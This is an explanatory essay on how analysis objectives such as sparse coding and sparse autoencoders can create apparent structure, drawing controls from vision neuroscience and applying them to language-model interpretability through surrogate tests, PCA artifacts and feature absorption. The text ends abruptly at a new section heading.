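# Separating artifacts of the analysis objective from structure in the studied system: controls from neuroscience and their use on language models

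## The problem: three places structure can come from

Many methods for studying brains and artificial neural networks work by optimisation. Each method allows a range of descriptions of the data and returns the one that scores best on a fixed quantity, called the analysis objective. The result nearly always has structure, some of which may come from the brain or network under study (the studied system). But some may come from the objective itself or from the way the researchers prepared the data, and structure from either of these sources is an artifact. Computational neuroscientists ran into this problem in the 1990s while studying vision. Researchers now face it again in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks such as language models.

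### Filters that resembled cells

*Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) reported that an algorithm trained on photographs had learned filters much like those of simple cells in primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area that processes signals from the eyes. A neuron's receptive field is the pattern of input that drives it. The receptive fields of simple cells are localised, oriented and bandpass, meaning that each cell responds only to a small part of the scene and prefers bars or edges at one angle and one scale. The algorithm used no recordings from a brain, only patches of 16 by 16 pixels cut from ten pictures of natural surroundings in the American northwest.

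After about 400,000 patches, the algorithm had converged on a set of 192 basis functions, small images that can be added together in different amounts to rebuild a patch. Olshausen and Field then mapped how the units responded to single spots, much as a physiologist maps a cell, and found receptive fields very similar in form to the basis functions. The basis functions matched the receptive fields of simple cells well, but not exactly. Their average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling of frequency), compared with about 1.5 for simple cells, and they were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times.

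The reasoning behind the algorithm goes back to Barlow (1961), who proposed in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* that sensory relays recode incoming messages to reduce their redundancy while losing little information. He defined redundancy as the fraction of a channel's capacity that a message leaves unused. Natural images are highly redundant, partly because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. The proposal grew into the efficient coding hypothesis, according to which sensory neurons represent natural stimuli with as little redundancy or activity as possible. Barlow offered his proposal as an "orientating" idea, because he thought that studying a relay without any idea of what it is for is like examining a wing without knowing that birds fly.

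Turning the idea into an algorithm requires deciding which redundancy to remove. Principal component analysis (PCA) removes pairwise correlations by finding mutually perpendicular directions of greatest variance. Whitening removes these correlations and also equalises the variance in all directions. If x is a data vector with its mean subtracted, and C is the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together, then the whitened vector is z = C^(−1/2) x, and its covariance matrix is the identity. Neither operation can pick up edges because, as Olshausen and Field (1996) point out in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, lines and edges show up only in statistics of three or more points, and PCA on natural patches accordingly returned components that were not localised and mostly resembled no known cell. Independent component analysis (ICA) goes beyond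 pairwise correlations and seeks directions whose outputs are statistically independent, usually starting from whitened data. Sparse coding has a related aim and describes each input as a sum of a few elements drawn from a larger learned set.

In vector form, the cost that sparse coding minimises is

E = ‖x − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σᵢ)

Here x is the image patch as a list of pixel values, φᵢ is the i-th basis function, and the coefficient aᵢ is the amount of φᵢ in the patch. The squared double bars denote the sum of squared differences over all pixels, so the first term is the squared reconstruction error. S is a sparseness penalty, such as log(1 + x²) or |x|, that penalises activity spread over many coefficients more than activity of the same variance in a few. The constant σᵢ is the typical size of aᵢ over many patches (its root mean square), and the positive constant λ sets the weight of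 sparseness relative to accuracy. Learning alternates between finding the coefficients that minimise E for each patch, with the basis functions fixed, and moving the basis functions slightly in the direction that lowers E on average.

Olshausen and Field also filtered the pictures before training. The filter whitened them, because squared error otherwise gives most of its weight to coarse detail, and damped the finest detail, where the rectangular pixel grid introduces artifacts.

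Olshausen and Field claimed that preserving information and keeping the code sparse are together "sufficient to account for" the main spatial properties of simple cells. Their claim is about what natural images and an objective can produce together. It leaves open whether V1 optimizes the same objective, since a different one can yield the same filters, as ICA does. The resemblance between the filters and simple cells also doesn't establish that the filters' shape is useful. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, measured how much redundancy the oriented ICA filters remove from natural images, and found a gain of only about 3% over a random transformation that merely decorrelates the pixels. Their result holds for linear filters, optionally with a simple nonlinearity after each one, and a richer model of V1 could give a different result. Still, the small gain makes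 it harder to explain oriented cells by redundancy reduction alone.

### The same cost function inside a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the network produces a vector of numbers, called its activations. The individual entries, or neurons, are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers suspected that this was due to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. If only a few features are active at once, a search for sparse combinations might recover them.

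A sparse autoencoder (SAE) carries out such a search. It is a small network with one wide hidden layer, trained to rebuild an activation vector h from a few active hidden units. Each hidden unit is a latent. The latent's encoder computes its activity fᵢ as a weighted sum of the entries of h plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. The latent's decoder direction dᵢ is the vector that it adds to the reconstruction in proportion to that activity, so the reconstruction is ĥ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ, where b is a constant vector. All the decoder directions together make up the dictionary. Training minimises, on average over a large body of text,

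L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

This is almost the same as the 1996 cost function, with activations in place of image patches and |x| as the penalty, one of the penalties Olshausen and Field tried. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAEs as a modern algorithm for the sparse coding problem.

| | Sparse coding of images | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Image patch x | Activation vector h |
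| Learned elements | Basis functions φᵢ | Decoder directions dᵢ |
| Coefficients | aᵢ, from a separate minimisation for every patch | fᵢ, from one pass through the encoder |
| Sparseness term | λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σᵢ) | λ Σᵢ \|fᵢ\|, or a cap on the number of active latents |

The encoder is the largest difference. Running a new minimisation for every token would be too slow for modern language models, so the SAE learns an encoder that predicts the coefficients directly. In both methods, an optimiser can lower the penalty without making anything sparser by shrinking all the coefficients and lengthening the learned vectors to compensate. To prevent this, Olshausen and Field adjusted the length of each basis function to hold the variance of its coefficient constant, while SAE builders usually fix the length of each decoder direction at one. Some newer designs do without λ. A Top-k SAE, for example, keeps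 the k largest latents for each input and sets the others to zero.

These choices affect what an SAE can find. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, show that every SAE solves the sparse coding problem under an extra constraint, which its encoder imposes. An ordinary encoder suits concepts that a flat boundary can separate from everything else. A Top-k encoder suits concepts that differ in angle and that all need about the same number of dimensions. If a network's concepts are arranged in some other way, an SAE can miss them, and its output may not show that anything is missing.

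### Data, system and analysis

Bricken and colleagues describe a latent that is active on Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. This may be a discovery about the network, but the structure could have come from three places.

Structure can come from the data. Arabic characters occur together and seldom appear amid English, so text is already clustered by script before any network processes it, and a network could pass those clusters on without using them. Structure can also come from the studied system. While learning to predict the next token, the network may have come to represent the script and use that representation. Theגthird source is the analysis, which includes the objective, the preprocessing and all the settings. For example, a sparseness penalty favours latents that are inactive on most tokens, so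 it favours rare categories with sharp borders over quantities that vary by degrees on every token, however important those quantities are to the network.

The analysis itself can contribute a lot of structure. When Olshausen and Field computed sparse coefficients with random basis functions, before any learning, the activity already had a kurtosis of 7.0, and training raised it to 20. Kurtosis measures how peaked and heavy-tailed a distribution is, with a Gaussian at zero on this scale. The sparsity penalty therefore produced some of the peakedness, so peaked activity alone doesn't show that the basis functions were well chosen.

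Preprocessing can also change the results. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained SAEs on activations from two language models, with and without whitening. For SAEs with an |x| penalty, whitening raised the average accuracy of single-latent probes (classifiers trained to read a property from one latent) from 0.757 to 0.812. It also raised a score for how selectively removing latents disturbs one category of text from 0.021 to 0.098, but lowered the share of variance that the SAEs reconstructed from 0.813 to 0.772. For Top-k SAEs, the selectivity score barely changed. The language models were the same throughout, so these differences come from the analysis. Sarawatula and Klindt recommend whitening as a default, and it may well be the better choice, but higher scores alone do not establish that the whitened dictionary is closer to what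 the network does.

Even the random numbers at the start of training affect which features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, varying just the random seed, and found that only 30% of the features were shared across seeds.

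It would be convenient if the three contributions simply added up, so that one could subtract the unwanted ones. They do not. The oriented filters of 1996 needed pictures that contain edges and also an objective sensitive to edges; PCA on natural patches gave nothing of the sort. To ask which of the two "really" produced the filters is a bit like asking whether the length or the width produced the area of a field. A better question is what would happen to the result if one source changed while the others stayed as they were, and that is something a researcher can find out by experiment. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did so for the studied system. They found that SAEs on networks with random weights can earn auto-interpretability scores close to those of SAEs on trained networks. (The score measures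 how well a language model, given a written explanation of a latent, predicts where that latent is active.)

### Objective as hypothesis, objective as instrument

The controls that neuroscientists devised need changes before they can be used on language models, because the analysis objective plays a different role in the two fields. In the work on vision, the objective was a hypothesis about the brain. Olshausen and Field asked in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set: A strategy employed by V1?* (1997) whether V1 itself might produce sparse codes. If it does, the sparseness penalty's effect on the filters explains the properties of the cells and is not an artifact. The 3% that Eichhorn and colleagues measured is evidence against one version of this hypothesis.

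In interpretability, the objective belongs to the measuring instrument. Language models are trained to predict text, not to minimise the cost function of an SAE that a researcher later trains on their activations, so anything that cost function adds to the result is distortion. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the dependence of every inference on its measurement "Principle 0". An objective can, however, be both part of the instrument and a hypothesis about the system. Braun's lecture notes *Sparse coding* (2020) describe the method as both a hypothesis about sensory cortex and a practical computational strategy, and SAEs also rest on a hypothesis, that networks store sparse features in superposition. But an SAE is a poor test of that hypothesis, because it returns a sparse description whether or not the network stores sparse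 features. Bricken and colleagues were also concerned that the instrument could be too powerful. They avoided stronger sparse coding algorithms partly because these might recover features from the activations that the model itself cannot access.

Structure that comes from the data can also be either a finding or a confound, depending on the claim. In vision research, it was the hoped-for finding. Olshausen and Field wrote that their result "should not come as a surprise", because natural images contain localised, oriented structures and a cortex adapted to such images ought to reflect them. For a claim about a network's computation, such structure may be a confound. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that their features could in theory represent only structure in the training data, with no relevance to what the network does, and then tested whether the features affected the model's output.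 Structure inherited from the text is a rival explanation if the claim is that the network uses the latent to predict Arabic text, but it hardly matters if the claim is only that Arabic script can be read off the activations.

The interpretability case also tends to be harder because a dictionary of latents usually has no independent measurement to compare it with. The 1996 filters came from photographs, and physiologists had separately measured the receptive fields with electrodes, so agreement between the two was informative. Researchers often judge a dictionary by whether its latents make sense to a reader, but artifacts can make sense too.

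### How a surrogate test works

Several controls end in the same small calculation. The researcher picks a statistic, a single number that is large when the claimed structure is present, and computes it on the real data. She then generates N sets of surrogate data, which keep chosen statistics of the real data and are otherwise random, and computes the same number on each. The surrogates embody a null model, an explicit account of how the data would look if the claimed structure were absent. If b of the N surrogates give a value at least as large as the real one, then

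p = (1 + b) / (N + 1)

The formula adds one to both b and N because, if the null model is true, the real data set is one more draw from the process that generated the surrogates. Its value is then equally likely to hold any rank among the N + 1 values, so the chance that b or fewer surrogates reach it is (b + 1)/(N + 1). With 999 surrogates, of which 12 reach the real value, p is 0.013. If none does, p is 0.001, the smallest value that 999 surrogates can give. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, warn against the common shortcut b/N, which can yield an impossible p of exactly zero and rejects true null models too often. By their formula, the shortcut with 20 surrogates and a 5% threshold rejects a true null model 9.5% of the time.

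The number of surrogates limits how small p can be, which becomes a practical problem when there are many tests. In an SAE with 131,000 latents, about 131 would reach p = 0.001 by chance, and a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would require more than 2.6 million surrogates. A remedy that needs fewer surrogates is to use the largest value over all latents as the single statistic, for both the real data and each surrogate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts a well-known example from neuroscience of what can happen without any correction. In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people in social situations to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found regions that predicted the emotional content.

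To catch artifacts, the researcher must run the surrogates through the entire analysis, including whitening, SAE training, and any step in which someone selects the best-looking features. Any structure the objective creates will then also appear in the surrogate results, so the comparison will account for it. If she instead trains the SAE once on real data and repeats only the final measurement on surrogates, she compares an optimised result with unoptimised ones, and a small p-value may reflect only the optimisation.

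A small p-value also rejects only the null model used to generate the surrogates. Photographs are easy to distinguish from white noise, but this isn't evidence about edges in particular. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several null models for neural networks, including random weights in the same architecture and checkpoints from partway through training. Each is used to test a different hypothesis. The paper describes the hard cases as effects that are large compared with chance but not compared with a randomised network.

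The control that takes the least effort is to work out on paper, without data, what the objective must return regardless of the input. An auditor can then run the method on inputs that lack the claimed structure, test whether it finds a known structure planted in the data, and vary the objective, starting point and settings. For patterns in recorded activity, the comparison is surrogate data that keep the recording's simple statistics. For a trained network, it is a copy with random weights or an SAE with part of its dictionary frozen. For probes and interventions, it is the same procedure with shuffled labels. Finally, the auditor checks the analysis's predictions against the system itself.

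## Work out in advance what the objective must produce

Any optimum of an objective must satisfy certain conditions, and a researcher can often derive them before seeing any results. She needs an explicit objective and one or two weak assumptions about the data, for example that nearby measurements are similar. A pattern that follows from these alone would appear for every brain or network that meets the assumptions, so it is weak evidence about the one under study. Researchers can derive such patterns for both PCA and sparse dictionary learning, and in both cases some of the patterns are easy to mistake for discoveries.

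### Why PCA returns waves

PCA uses only the covariance matrix C of the data. Its components are the eigenvectors of C, the directions that multiplication by C stretches without turning. The stretching factor, or eigenvalue, equals the variance of the data along that direction. Two data sets with the same covariance matrix therefore have the same components, however different they are otherwise. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, give three data sets with the same components: a single Gaussian cloud, a mixture of several Gaussian clouds, and the outline of a dinosaur.

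Suppose now that the data are the brightness values of pixels arranged in a ring, and that the covariance of two pixels depends only on how far apart they are. Each row of C is then the row above it moved along by one place, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Such a matrix is called circulant, and its eigenvectors are waves that fit a whole number of cycles into the ring. This is because rotating the ring by one pixel leaves C unchanged, so multiplying a pattern by C and then rotating it gives the same result as rotating it first. Rotation changes a wave's phase but not its frequency, so multiplication by C cannot mix waves of different frequencies. Since C is also symmetric, it cannot shift a wave along the ring and can only rescale it.

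If cⱼ is the covariance of pixels j steps apart on a ring of n pixels, the eigenvalue of a wave with k cycles is

vₖ = Σⱼ cⱼ cos(2πjk/n), with j running from 0 to n − 1

A ring of four pixels is small enough to check by hand. If each pixel has variance 1, covariance 0.5 with its two neighbours and covariance 0.25 with the pixel opposite, the first row of C is (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.5). A cosine that completes one cycle around the ring has the values 1, 0, −1 and 0, so its eigenvalue is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The other eigenvalues can be calculated the same way.

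| Cycles around the ring | Component (before scaling to length one) | Eigenvalue | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.25 | 56.25% |
| 1 | (1, 0, −1, 0) | 0.75 | 18.75% |
| 1 | (0, 1, 0, −1) | 0.75 | 18.75% |
| 2 | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.25 | 6.25% |

The covariances on this ring fall off with distance, which is enough to put the uniform pattern first, the slow waves next and the fastest alternation last, even though nothing on the ring oscillates. The two slow waves have equal eigenvalues, so PCA may return any perpendicular pair of mixtures of them. Plotting each pixel's entry in the second component against its entry in the third puts the four pixels at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), evenly spaced around a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) demonstrates that the months of the year can form a circle for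 the same reason, if the chance that two months occur together in text depends only on the interval between them.

Most data do not wrap around. For a line of pixels, C still has the same value all along each diagonal, but the values no longer wrap around from one edge of the matrix to the other, and exact formulas for the eigenvalues exist only in special cases. *Circulant Singular Spectrum Analysis* (2020), a paper on extracting signals from time series, shows that the matrices for the line and the ring become equivalent as they grow, so the ring's results approximately hold for long lines. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, extends the result to square grids in any number of dimensions, where the components also correspond to the wave frequencies that fit the grid.

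Photographs nearly meet the assumption, because any part of a scene can fall anywhere in a patch. PCA on photographic patches should therefore return two-dimensional waves, which are oriented stripes. When Olshausen and Field computed the 64 components of patches of 8 by 8 pixels, the first few looked oriented. Readers could easily have connected them with the oriented cells of visual cortex, or with the edges in the pictures.

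Olshausen and Field ruled out edges as the source of the PCA components by testing images without them. Any image is a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). An edge appears where the crests of many waves line up, so randomising the phases while keeping the amplitudes destroys the edges and leaves cloudy noise. PCA on this noise gave "identical-looking components". The components appear oriented because they combine a few low-frequency waves, which carry most of the variance in natural scenes. This result follows from the algebra, because the amplitudes alone determine the covariance at every distance. Someone who derived this first would have known that the components could not be evidence about edges, and would have needed the noise images only to confirm that real photographs are close enough to the ideal case.

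### Phantom oscillations

In recordings of brain activity, time takes the place of position. Shinn (2023), in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, showed that smooth recordings yield wave-like principal components even if the signals contain no oscillation. Because brains do have rhythms, a neuroscientist could mistake a wave in the leading component for one. Dyer and Kording, in their commentary on Shinn's work, describe the same effect in brief signals that are shifted in time relative to each other.

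The effect of shifts is simple to derive, and *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* does so for a common experimental situation. Suppose every neuron in a population produces the same bell-shaped response z(t), scaled by its own factor aᵢ. All the activity then lies along one direction, and PCA finds a single component. But researchers often pool neurons from different sessions, and an animal does not begin its response at exactly the same moment each time. Neuron i therefore has its own small time shift τᵢ, and its response is approximately

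yᵢ(t) = aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

where z′ is the slope of the bell curve. The slope is positive on the way up and negative on the way down, so it looks like one cycle of a wave, and PCA returns it as a second component. The next term in the approximation adds a third component with three humps. In a real data set from a memory task, the second and third components closely resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one, and the paper accordingly treats them as likely artifacts.

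The size of the effect is also predictable. If a bell curve has a standard deviation of 300 milliseconds and its shifts have a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, the second component has about 6% as much variance as the first (half the squared ratio of the shifts' standard deviation to the curve's). This share is small, but it could easily stand out above the noise in a large, clean recording.

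A derivation can also identify results that the objective does *not* explain. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) studies networks trained to predict properties of atomic nuclei, and checks the vectors they learned for each number of protons for the signature of phantom oscillations. In that signature, each component has its own frequency, and lower frequencies explain more variance. The first two components of the learned vectors separate even numbers from odd ones. An even–odd split is the fastest alternation possible, and smoothness would put it last, as in the bottom row of the table for the four-pixel ring. Smoothness therefore can't explain why the split appears among the leading components. The same plot shows periodicity along the sequence of proton numbers, which on its own would be weaker evidence, since smooth data could produce a slow wave.

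Even a predicted shape can carry some information about the system. For a smooth process with a beginning and an end, the two leading components (after subtracting the average over time) are roughly cosines with half a cycle and one full cycle. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola, so the arch can appear without any special dynamics in the system. However, a commenter on the blog post *the purposeful drunkard* points out that in a process with distinct stages, the top of the arch tends to fall at the midpoint of the development, even if that is far from the midpoint in elapsed time. The position of the top may therefore depend on the system.

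### What an optimal dictionary can contain

Dorrell (2026) gives the corresponding derivation for sparse dictionaries in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, using an ideal version of the problem that an SAE solves. It has the cost and constraints of an ordinary SAE with an L1 penalty (|x|), but no encoder has to compute the activities. Dorrell asks what must be true of a dictionary if no small change to it lowers the cost.

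The most useful answer concerns pairs of latents, such as one for "dog" and one for "labrador", where "labrador" is active only on tokens where "dog" is also active. If we add a small multiple ε of the dog direction to the labrador direction, we can keep the reconstruction unchanged by lowering the dog latent's activity on each labrador token by εf, where f is the labrador latent's activity on that token.

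The penalty does not stay as it was. The dog latent has lost an activity of εf. The tilted labrador direction is slightly too long, by ε cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two directions. Restoring it to length one means raising the labrador activity by εf cos θ. The total activity has changed by

−εf(1 − cos θ)

which is a saving unless the two directions are identical. The original dictionary was therefore not optimal. An optimal dictionary never contains a latent that is active only while another one is.

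Tokens on which "labrador" is active and "dog" is off can block this change, because there the dog latent's activity would have to become negative. It is possible to get round the obstacle by raising the dog latent everywhere and letting the constant vector b cancel the increase, but then the penalty rises on every token. Comparing the saving with this extra cost gives a condition for any two latents i and j:

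min(fⱼ/mⱼ) ≤ 1 − cos θᵢⱼ ≤ max(fⱼ/mⱼ)

Here mⱼ is the average activity of latent j over all tokens, and the minimum and maximum are over the tokens where latent i is off. If j is active only when i is active, the maximum is zero, and the condition holds only if the two latents have identical directions. The lower bound excludes pairs with similar directions where at least one of the two latents is active on every token. The full condition covers all latents together. For each latent i, the list of values 1 − cos θᵢⱼ must be a weighted average of the lists of fⱼ/mⱼ on tokens where i is off.

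Two features can be strongly correlated and still satisfy the condition, provided that each covers its full range while the other is off. Mutually exclusive categories such as "mammal" and "fish" satisfy it if their directions are orthogonal and some tokens belong to no category. If about half of all tokens or more belong to none, the categories satisfy it whatever the angle between their directions. The objective therefore favors lists of alternatives over hierarchies, regardless of the network's own representation.

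### Splitting and absorption

This preference accounts for two well-known oddities of SAEs. In feature splitting, a broad latent in a small SAE is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger SAE. Bricken and colleagues found, for example, that a latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) split into separate latents for digits, letters and encoded ASCII characters. The second oddity is feature absorption. In *A Is for Absorption*, Chanin et al. (2024) tested many SAEs on identifying a word's first letter, where the correct answer is known for every token. They found latents that seemed to stand for a letter but failed to fire on some words that begin with it. A latent for "starts with S" might not fire on "short", which has its own latent.

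A small calculation shows how the penalty leads to absorption. If a network represents "animal" and "dog" by orthogonal unit vectors **a** and **d**, the activation vector is **a** + **d** on a dog token, because every dog is an animal, and **a** on a token for any other animal. An SAE with one latent for each direction reconstructs the dog token with an activity of 1 in both latents, for a penalty of 2. If the second latent's direction is instead the unit vector (**a** + **d**)/√2, an activity of √2 in that latent alone reconstructs the dog token equally well, for a penalty of about 1.41. The penalty on tokens for other animals is 1 in both cases. Training therefore favors the merged latent, which lowers the penalty without worsening the reconstruction.

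Training can get there in small steps, because the penalty on total activity falls throughout. When the dog latent's direction includes half of **a**, dog tokens need an activity of 0.5 from the animal latent and √1.25 ≈ 1.12 from the dog latent, for a total of 1.62. At the end, the animal latent still fires on cats and horses but never on dogs. Someone reading the texts that activate it most would call it "animal" and probably wouldn't notice that dogs are missing.

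Till (2024) had already argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* that the L1 penalty may cause latents to represent common combinations of features instead of the features themselves. Chanin et al. also suspected a fundamental cause after changing the size and sparsity of their SAEs did not remove the problem. Dorrell adds that splitting and absorption are the same thing, because both turn a hierarchy into a list of exclusive categories. An "animal" latent with gaps, for example, represents the category "animals that have no latent of their own".

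In the example, the network has a separate direction for "animal" by construction, but the SAE returns no latent that is active on all animals. So if a real SAE splits a concept, an auditor can't tell from the split whether the network has the general concept, because the objective would have split it even if the network had it.

The form of the penalty matters, too. Some SAEs penalise the number of active latents and ignore how strongly they are active. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive what happens in this case to a family of k concepts that are all active at once, each consisting of a shared parent direction plus its own orthogonal part of length α. With one latent per concept, the reconstruction is exact and the penalty is λk. With a single latent for the parent, the penalty is only λ, but the k individual parts are missing, which adds a squared error of α²k. The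 single latent is cheaper when

λ > α²k/(k − 1)

For three active concepts and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. Above it, the specific latents merge into the general one. Zhang and colleagues also call this "absorption", although it is the reverse of what happens in the dog example. If only one concept is active at a time, merging never improves the objective.

Zhang and colleagues checked the formula on synthetic data by comparing the two costs directly, and it was accurate to within about 5% in all 30 settings. This mostly confirms the algebra. In a harder test with trained Top-k SAEs, the crossover was close to the predicted place in 12 of 16 settings, and the other four SAEs kept a parent latent alongside some specific ones. In SAEs trained on the small language model Pythia-160m, the balance between parent and child directions followed the predicted ordering across families of related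 words, including families held out for the test (partial correlations of −0.605 at one layer and −0.914 at another). Top-k SAEs have no λ, so such a test can confirm only the ordering.

### Wide dictionaries, opposite pairs and leftovers

A saving like the one from 2 to 1.41 units is possible whenever a token activates two latents with different directions, because a single latent that points straight at the token could rebuild it with less total activity. With enough latents, the ideal dictionary therefore keeps splitting them until each token activates at most one. Dorrell shows that the splitting stops only when every direction in which data lie, as seen from the constant vector b, has its own latent, or when the remaining errors are so small that a new latent would add more penalty than it removes error. The data therefore limit how many latents are used. When he trained a dictionary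 of 30 latents on points that formed a cross in two dimensions, only four ever became active, one for each arm. But activations from a language model point in a vast number of directions, so a wider SAE will nearly always find finer categories, and the number of categories depends on the width of the SAE as much as on the network.

The same reasoning, applied in one dimension, explains a pattern that Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) reported in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They examined latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens, which is surprising for a method that rewards sparseness, and found that most of the very dense ones came in pairs with almost exactly opposite directions.

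If five tokens have the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 along some direction and the constant b is 0, one latent can rebuild them all with a total activity of 10. If b is the median, 2, the activities are the distances from it, 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, which total 6. But activities can't be negative, so the values below the median need a second latent that points the opposite way. For the values 0, 0, 0, 3 and 4, the median is the lowest value, so one latent is enough. Dorrell proves that in the limit of a small penalty, the ideal dictionary uses one latent for a quantity that sits at its minimum more than half the time, and an opposite pair otherwise. It never needs a third, even if a few tokens have extreme values. This result agrees with the observation that dense latents are active on at most about half of all tokens. As a further check, the pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative activities.

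Dorrell derives a similar condition for concepts the dictionary leaves out. A concept can stay in the residual, the part of the activations that the SAE fails to rebuild, if it varies widely on tokens where each latent is off, but not if it occurs only together with some latent. If a dictionary has a "dog" latent and none for "labrador", an optimal solution must include some of the labrador direction in the dog latent, even if the two directions are perpendicular in the network. A stronger penalty loosens the condition, so the dictionary can omit more structure. A concept's absence from a dictionary is therefore poor evidence that the network lacks it, and a latent's direction may include contributions from narrower concepts that have no latents of their own.

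### Checking the conditions on a real SAE

Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on a public SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on activations from layer 8 of the language model GPT-2 small as it processed OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. He checked all pairs among the 3,700 latents that were active on more than 0.5% of about 65,000 tokens of the same kind of text. All of the roughly 14 million pairs satisfied the condition.

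Passing is easier than it appears from this number. The upper bound is a maximum over tokens, so a single token can be enough to satisfy it. For example, suppose a child latent is active with strength 1 on one token in 200, and its direction is orthogonal to its parent's. Its average activity is 0.005, so the pair passes if the child ever reaches a strength of 0.005 while the parent is off. A pair of latents that looks like a hierarchy in practice could therefore pass.

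The condition can nevertheless fail, as Dorrell showed by applying the same SAE to activations for which nobody had trained it. He first kept the text and changed the layer:

| Layer of GPT-2 small | Share of variance not reconstructed | Pairs that break the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 146 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 22 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 8 (used in training) | 0.14 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 3 |

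The violations become more frequent at some distance from layer 8, but a worse SAE fit doesn't always mean more of them. At layer 10 the SAE's reconstruction is worse than a constant would be, yet there are only three violations. Most of the violations at layer 6 come from one latent. At layer 8 this latent is active on 6% to 38% of tokens at each of the first 40 positions in a text, but at layer 6 it is active on all of them. Other latents that respond only to early positions are therefore active only when this one is.

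Changing the text has a similar effect. English Wikipedia produced no violating pairs, while German, French and computer code did. One latent responds to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". In French text it is active nearly everywhere, and latents for ordinary grammar appear to be nested within it. In Python code, a latent for stray spaces became the parent of a latent that responds to islands and beaches on web pages. The result for the condition on residuals also depended on the text. Dorrell calculated the smallest penalty that would make the residuals consistent with an optimum and divided it by the penalty used in training, so a ratio above 1 is a violation. The ratio was between 0.19 and 0.35 for web text and for Wikipedia in three languages, and between 1.0 and 1.9 for code.

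These failures make the conditions a quick test of whether a dictionary suits the data someone wants to apply it to. A researcher who ran this SAE on Python code would find latents in neat hierarchies and might conclude that the network organises code that way, when the hierarchies result from using the dictionary on unfamiliar text. It would be equally wrong to treat the lack of strict hierarchies on the SAE's own training text as a finding, because the objective excludes them.

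### Where the derivations stop

Dorrell's results all concern ideal optima, which training may not reach. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, looked for the merging seen in the dog example in SAEs trained on artificial data. The data combined 256 known directions in a space of 64 dimensions, and in some settings every direction belonged to a pair in which the child was active only with its parent. Mathematicians have proved that the ideal dictionary for a single such pair has one latent for the parent and one for the merged direction. None of Plascencia's 200 SAEs contained a merged latent by the study's definition, and none recovered all the true directions. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but their latents mostly pointed well away from any true direction (the typical best cosine was between 0.5 and 0.7) and were active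 at least ten times as often as the true features. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained with a more common optimiser, gave the same result.

It is unclear how much of this applies to SAEs in ordinary use. About eight features were active at a time, which is a lot for 64 dimensions, and the SAEs were trained without the usual methods for reviving unused latents. The cause could be the encoder, the large number of features, the finite sample or the path that training took. Chanin et al. did find absorption in SAEs trained on real language models, which is consistent with the derivation. Still, a derived pattern is a prediction that has to be checked in the trained SAE, and its absence may mean only that training stopped short of the optimum.

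A second limit, which matters more for an auditor, is that a pattern can follow from the objective and also reflect something in the network. An auditor who dismisses every pattern that the objective predicts may therefore miss real structure. Sun and colleagues tested whether the dense latents reflect something in the network. They took an SAE trained on layer 25 of the language model Gemma 2 2B, found the subspace that its dense latents span, and removed that subspace from the activations. A new SAE trained on what was left had far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace of an equally large set of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared again. If density were a by-product of training, dense latents should have returned in both cases.

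Some of these dense directions also have identifiable roles. Several track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph, which is relevant at every token and so need not be sparse. Removing the direction of one opposite pair changed how evenly the model spread probability over possible next tokens. The change was much smaller when Sun and colleagues froze the normalisation step through which they believed the direction works. The rule against negative activities splits the dense direction into two opposite latents, but the direction itself comes from the activations, so an auditor who dismissed the pairs as a predicted artifact would have wrongly dismissed the direction too.

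## Run the method on inputs that lack the claimed structure

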